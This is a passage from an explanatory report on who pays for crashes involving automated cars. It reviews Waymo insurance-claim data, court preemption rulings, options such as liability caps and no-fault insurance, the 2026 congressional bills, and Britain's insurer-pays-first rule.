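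Marchant later came to a more pessimistic view in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), written with the computer scientist Rida Bazzi. They point out that because an autonomous car can see in the dark and react faster than a person, a lawyer can argue after almost any collision that the car should have avoided a crash that someone else caused. In 2017 a motorcyclist in San Francisco collided with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but he sued, and General Motors settled. Marchant and Bazzi also expect jurors to be harsh on unfamiliar technology, and harsher still on safety products that hurt people. This would lead to more and larger punitive damages, which Smith's estimates leave out. They conclude that some public intervention may be necessary.

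The $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla supports Marchant and Bazzi on that point, although the car in that case was only Level 2 and the company's marketing was part of the evidence. The motorcycle case is weaker evidence, because the terms are secret and General Motors may have paid very little to settle it. Marchant and Bazzi also say that fear of juries was "no doubt" part of the reason companies slowed their plans in 2019, but that is their own inference. The explanation they report is that companies did not know how safe the cars had to be or how to prove it.

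### Waymo's insurance claims

Data on how many claims automation prevents now exist for one company, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and runs taxis with nobody at the wheel (Level 4 on the SAE scale). *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* (2024) used data from the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86 and 90 percent against 2018–2021 models with features such as automatic braking, which suggests that having newer cars explains little of the difference.

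The counts behind these percentages are small. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26, according to the company's announcement as reproduced in Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*. With two injury claims, a standard calculation that allows for chance puts the true reduction between about 72 and 99 percent. Both claims were still open, so their final cost, the *k* in the formula, was unknown. Waymo's total injury bill would be higher than human drivers' only if its injury claims cost more than 13 times as much on average.

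Liability claims also miss many crashes that other people cause. An earlier comparison based on police reports covered 7.1 million Waymo miles and found smaller reductions of 55 percent in all crashes and 80 percent in crashes with injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Deaths, which can lead to the most expensive lawsuits, are too rare for either comparison. At the national rate of about 35,000 deaths in 3.15 trillion miles, 25.3 million miles of driving would result in about 0.3 deaths. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the guide, and Susan Paddock calculated that it would take at least 275 million miles to show that an autonomous car was as safe as a human driver. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026.

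Other companies' cars may be much less safe than Waymo's. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless pilot had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in its later service, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Cruise's rates were higher than any of the human rates in the same comparison. If fear of liability had delayed Cruise, it would have kept cars more dangerous than human drivers off the road.

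### Deployment without a liability shield

According to TalksOnLaw, by late 2026 Waymo was giving about half a million paid rides a week in more than ten American cities, and Tesla had begun some rides in Austin without a human supervisor on board. Congress had not limited either company's liability, so these services are hard to reconcile with the prediction that lawsuits might doom the technology.

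Similar predictions have failed before. Smith recalls a 1993 report for the Federal Highway Administration that warned liability would probably deter companies from developing advanced vehicle controls unless the federal government limited it. Carmakers received no special exemption but went on to sell driver-assistance systems widely. Car rental companies once said that liability for customers' crashes threatened their existence. Some years earlier, one large company had reported spending 8 to 11 percent of its revenue on liability settlements, close to the share of an ordinary motorist's costs that goes to liability insurance.

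None of this shows how much sooner driverless taxis would have arrived under more lenient law, because nobody can observe when Waymo would have started if people could not sue it. The companies that started are also a biased sample. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, can afford a bad verdict, while a smaller company that gave up for fear of one would not appear in claims data.

Companies also faced other obstacles. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later closed the business. Mercedes-Benz paused its Level 3 system in early 2026, citing limited benefit to customers. Smith suggests a test of whether liability is the real obstacle. A company that blames liability could show the public a production-ready system and promise to release it once particular rules change.

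Vaccines provide better evidence that liability can hold back a product that saves lives. Marchant and Bazzi claim that large awards deterred new vaccines, citing a 1985 National Research Council report. For product liability in general, though, Smith calls the effects on safety and innovation "unclear and contested". Even a reliable measure of how long liability delayed a car would not show that the law had done harm, because a company that spends an extra year testing for fear of lawsuits may find a fault that would have killed someone.

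## Should legislators limit liability or override state tort law?

Legislators could decide who pays for crashes before the courts do, and without proof that lawsuits are delaying safer cars. The RAND guide describes five ways to do this in the chapter *Liability Implications of Autonomous Vehicle Technology* and the one after it. Anderson and his co-authors recommended none of them, preferring to leave the matter to courts, which could compare an automated car with one driven by an average person. They warned that laws to reduce liability "may do more harm than good".

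### A limit on what manufacturers owe

The simplest option is a federal statute that caps or removes manufacturers' liability for certain kinds of automation. The injured person, her health insurer, or the driver's insurer, if there was a driver, would then have to pay the medical bills.

Anderson and his colleagues doubted that such a law could pass, and they expected difficulty defining which technology it covered. They also doubted that it would be good policy, because tort law gives manufacturers a reason to be careful and gives victims compensation and a recognized way to prove that someone wronged them. If the aim is to encourage cars that make other people safer, they noted, Congress could subsidize those cars directly, as it did with tax credits for electric cars.

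Congress has protected promising technologies before. In 1986 it limited drug companies' liability for childhood vaccines, but it also set up a federal programme that compensates injured people without proof of fault, using money from a tax on each dose. A cap on carmakers' liability alone would limit what people injured in crashes could recover in lawsuits without creating a similar programme to compensate them.

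Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, with some exceptions, nobody can sue the manufacturer of a small aircraft over a plane more than 18 years old, even for negligence. American companies shipped nearly 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, resumed production after the act, and industry shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000, still far below the 1978 level. Some of that recovery probably came from the strong economy of the late 1990s.

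In a 2012 paper, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes on either side of the age limit. They found, surprisingly, that the end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in the probability of an accident. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and took more precautions. This supports limiting liability when the customer controls the risk. It might apply to a driver using lane keeping, but a passenger in a driverless taxi can take no comparable precautions except wearing a seat belt. An 18-year limit would also not help a manufacturer worried about the first few years of a new car.

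Manufacturers may be able to limit some of their liability without action by Congress. Anderson and his co-authors mention Bryant Walker Smith's suggestion that manufacturers sell automated driving as a service and set the terms by contract. A taxi passenger might accept such terms in an app, but a pedestrian hit by the taxi would not have agreed to them.

### When federal standards displace lawsuits

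A manufacturer can normally cite its compliance with a federal safety standard in its defence, but under section 4 of the Third Restatement, a jury may consider that compliance and still find the design defective. Federal preemption can end the case altogether. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when a state claim would conflict with federal law even though no statute specifically forbids it.

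The Supreme Court found implied preemption in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), by a 5–4 vote. Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda with no air bag and argued that Honda was negligent for leaving it out. The federal standard at the time required air bags or other automatic restraints in only some new cars, because the Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices and a gradual introduction. A state-law duty to install an air bag in every car would have defeated that plan.

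The Court has since been more reluctant to let federal rules override state tort law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a woman lost an arm after a clinic injected her with a drug whose label federal regulators had approved. The Court allowed her claim, six to three, because the company could have strengthened the warning itself. The facts of *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) were closer to those of *Geier*. The federal standard let Mazda choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for an inner rear seat, and Mazda chose the lap belt. All eight participating justices allowed a deceased passenger's family to sue because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the standard.

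Together, *Geier* and *Williamson* suggest that a manufacturer needs more than a federal standard permitting its design to block a state tort claim. It also has to show that regulators wanted companies to be free to choose that design, and that a verdict would interfere with that freedom. If NHTSA deliberately encouraged carmakers to try different sensors, a company might be able to make that argument against a claim that it should have used lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

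Congress could remove the doubt through express preemption. As the guide describes it, Congress would ask NHTSA for detailed performance standards and declare that they displace state tort law. The victim would then bear the loss whenever the car met the standard. Supporters say that an expert agency can judge a design better than a jury can, and that manufacturers should not face 51 sets of requirements, one for each state and the District of Columbia.

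Anderson and his colleagues thought the technology was changing too quickly for legislators to limit liability or override state tort law. A government official told them that setting standards for it would be like "the elephant sitting on the mouse running a race". They also noted the argument that tort law exists partly to right wrongs. A federal standard may prevent injuries as effectively as a lawsuit would, but it doesn't compensate someone who is injured anyway.

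Anderson has since added that preemption would stop state law from developing. In the Tesla case in Florida, for example, Judge Bloom had to decide whether messages on a car's screen count as warnings and whether a manual that exists only in electronic form is good enough. A broad preemption law could have ended the case before she reached either question.

NHTSA still has no standard for how well a car must drive itself. According to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, the agency spent the first half of 2026 proposing to remove requirements that make little sense without a driver, such as windshield wipers and a brake pedal. Its brake proposal would keep the rules on stopping distance but leaves open whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario", which would usually be the issue in a lawsuit over driving software.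 In June a United Nations body approved a global regulation for automated driving with American support, but Covington notes that it will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes its own rule.

Trial lawyers, who represent injured people and earn fees from these cases, oppose preemption more firmly. *Driven to Safety*, a 2017 report by their national organization, the American Association for Justice, argued that state courts could adapt to self-driving cars as they had to earlier technologies, and that liability pushes manufacturers to build safer cars. The guide is closer to this position than its worries about delay might suggest. Although it says that regulators could require the most promising technology and exempt its manufacturers from state claims, and lists that idea for further research, the same chapter also sets out the case against preemption. The next chapter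 says it is "not clear" that suspending the ordinary operation of tort law is justified.

### Leaving the loss with owners

Two of the options would keep most claims with car owners and their insurers, who already handle them. With no-fault insurance, each victim's own insurer would pay, and nobody would have to work out whether the driver or the software caused a minor collision. Anderson and his co-authors saw that as an advantage but said the option might be "politically unrealistic". In earlier research, Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll had found that no-fault cost more than its supporters had hoped.

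Anderson later raised another problem, that no-fault insurance could weaken the incentive to buy a safer car. As an invented example, suppose an automated car prevents $100 a year of injuries to its own occupants and $300 a year of injuries to people in other cars. When the driver at fault pays, the owner's premium can fall by up to $400. Under a pure no-fault system, the other people's insurers save the $300, so the owner saves only $100. If the technology costs $200 a year, it is worth buying only when the driver at fault pays. In practice, no-fault states allow lawsuits over serious injuries, which makes the difference smaller.

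The other option is for the law to presume, regardless of the evidence, that a human is in control. Every car would have a designated "driver" who would be responsible for a crash even if the car was doing all the driving, and that person's insurer would pay. One developer told the RAND team that "having an operator in control allows the industry to move forward". A carmaker that favoured this view criticized Google for demonstrating its car with a blind man in it.

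Surprisingly, the only drawback the guide mentions for this proposal is that a legislature would have to act. But at SAE Levels 4 and 5, the presumption would make people pay for crashes they could not have prevented, while the company that wrote the software paid nothing. The presumption makes more sense at Level 2, but the law can already hold an inattentive driver responsible there without it.

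### Insuring against many crashes at once

The fifth option leaves liability unchanged and helps insurers pay for it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, terrorism insurance became hard to buy, and in 2002 Congress created a federal reinsurance programme, in which the government shares very large losses with insurers. The guide suggests that Congress could do something similar if liability for automated cars created unusual problems. The guide raises no specific objection to this idea but leaves it out of the list of options in its final chapter.

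The argument for a backstop rests on Anderson's worry that hacking or a shared software fault could cause losses too correlated to insure. Suppose an insurer covers a million cars, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a crash that costs $100,000. The insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year for about 1,000 crashes. If the crashes are independent, that total will usually vary by only about 3 percent. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a software fault crashes every car. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in almost every year and $100 billion in the year of the fault. Few insurers could pay that, and insuring more of the same cars would increase the loss.

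A real fault would probably affect only cars in certain conditions, and a manufacturer might stop the fleet after the first few crashes. In a 2019 RAND study, *When Autonomous Vehicles Are Hacked, Who Is Liable?*, Anderson and his co-authors expected existing civil liability law to be flexible enough for most claims over hacked cars. But a victim with a good claim may still get nothing if the manufacturer is bankrupt.

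A government backstop would interfere with tort law less than the other options, because victims would keep their right to sue and manufacturers would still pay for ordinary crashes. But the public would bear part of the largest losses. Insurers with less at stake would also have less reason to demand good security from the carmakers they cover, unless the government charged for the backstop or set its own security requirements.

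### The bills before Congress

Recent activity in Congress has mostly concerned preemption. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in February. The bill would require the manufacturer of any system at SAE Levels 3 to 5 to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. If the manufacturer had one, no state could ban the sale of the car. States also could not require their own crash reports from manufacturers.

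The bill preempts state rules about vehicles, but it provides that complying with its main requirements "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law on which most injury claims rest. It also leaves traffic law, insurance and general consumer protection to the states.

Existing federal vehicle safety law has a similar clause, and the Supreme Court held in *Geier* that it did not rule out implied preemption. A manufacturer could therefore still argue implied preemption under Latta's bill. The argument would probably be weak, because a safety case is the company's own account of its design and does not show that regulators wanted that design. A safety case might even help a plaintiff by showing which dangers the company had considered before the crash.

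A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to advance the bill. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had co-written the draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Opponents objected to the limits on state authority and wanted more data from manufacturers. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety complained that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. Latta and Dingell had introduced similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021, all of which failed.

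In May the full Energy and Commerce Committee sent a broader vehicle-safety bill to the House by 48 votes to 1, according to its press release *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act was not among the 16 bills. The same week, the transportation committee approved rules for self-driving trucks as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill. Manufacturers would have to show that such a truck is at least as safe as one driven by a person, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite that title, only the committee had passed these rules, not the full House.

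A less prominent proposal would affect injury claims much more. Under the existing clause, meeting a federal safety standard "does not exempt" a company from liability at common law. The *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026), written for the highway bill, would replace those words with "exempts" and add "for failure to exceed such standard". American Trucking Associations' *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026) reports that the highway bill now includes similar language.

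In August, members of both chambers introduced the idea as a separate bill. The U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* and its House counterpart would bar common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond what the applicable federal standards require. The sponsors' press release, *Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits* (2026), mainly concerns trucking, but it lists the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, as a supporter.

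Supporters of preemption, according to Anderson and his colleagues, argue that an expert agency's judgment should count for more than a jury's hindsight. This argument is most persuasive where NHTSA has studied a feature and chosen a standard for it. It is much weaker for driving software. A manufacturer would say that it met every applicable standard, and a plaintiff would answer that no standard applied to the part that failed, so there was no standard to exceed. The plaintiff seems to have the better reading, but settling the question might take years of appeals.

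The uncertainty would grow if Congress passed both this bill and the SELF DRIVE Act. Under Latta's bill, the Secretary of Transportation would have to issue a federal safety standard requiring safety cases. A company that completed one could then claim to have met the applicable standard for its driving system, and argue that an injured person was demanding more than the standard required. Courts might reject that argument, since a rule about documenting a design differs from a rule about how the car must drive. Congress could easily prevent the dispute by stating that a safety case is no defence to an injury claim.

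Another proposed change to the highway bill, the *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (2026), would bar punitive damages against companies that complied with certain federal standards. Most of what Tesla owes in the Florida case is punitive damages, so such a rule could matter a great deal to carmakers. It would not help with a danger that no standard addresses, such as a Level 2 system that works on roads it was not designed for.

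None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won the House in November, and Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the likely next chair of the transportation committee, does not plan to start from scratch on the highway bill. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in early January will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce the SELF DRIVE Act in a House where its preemption of state rules will probably be harder to pass.

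### State laws and the British alternative

States have written some rules of their own. Under a 2019 Florida law, the automated driving system counts as the car's operator while it is engaged, even if a person is inside. This is nearly the opposite of presuming human control, but it applies to traffic law and does not itself decide who compensates a victim. Florida also protects a carmaker from liability when another company converts its car into an autonomous one and the conversion causes the injury. This limit is narrow enough to avoid most of the guide's objections.

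In 2016, Michigan went further by requiring manufacturers that run automated taxi fleets under the state's programme to assume liability for crashes in which the driving system is at fault. Victims therefore know whom to pursue, but "at fault" still needs a definition, and the state's no-fault insurance rules continue to apply.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while lawfully driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim first. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. It can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, and it can refuse to cover a policyholder who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

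An American insurer can also pay first and then pursue the manufacturer, but it usually pays only if its customer was legally responsible, and the customer may not be responsible when the car was driving itself. The British rule makes the insurer pay in that case too. It also keeps the manufacturer exposed to liability, which a federal cap would not.

The hard questions about defects remain, but two companies argue over them after the victim has been paid. If proving a defect costs more than the claim is worth, the insurer will absorb the loss and owners will pay for it through their premiums. A state that copied the system would also have to review its insurance minimums. British drivers must carry unlimited cover for injuries to other people, while many American states require only about $25,000 per injured person, which may not pay for surgery and one night in intensive care.
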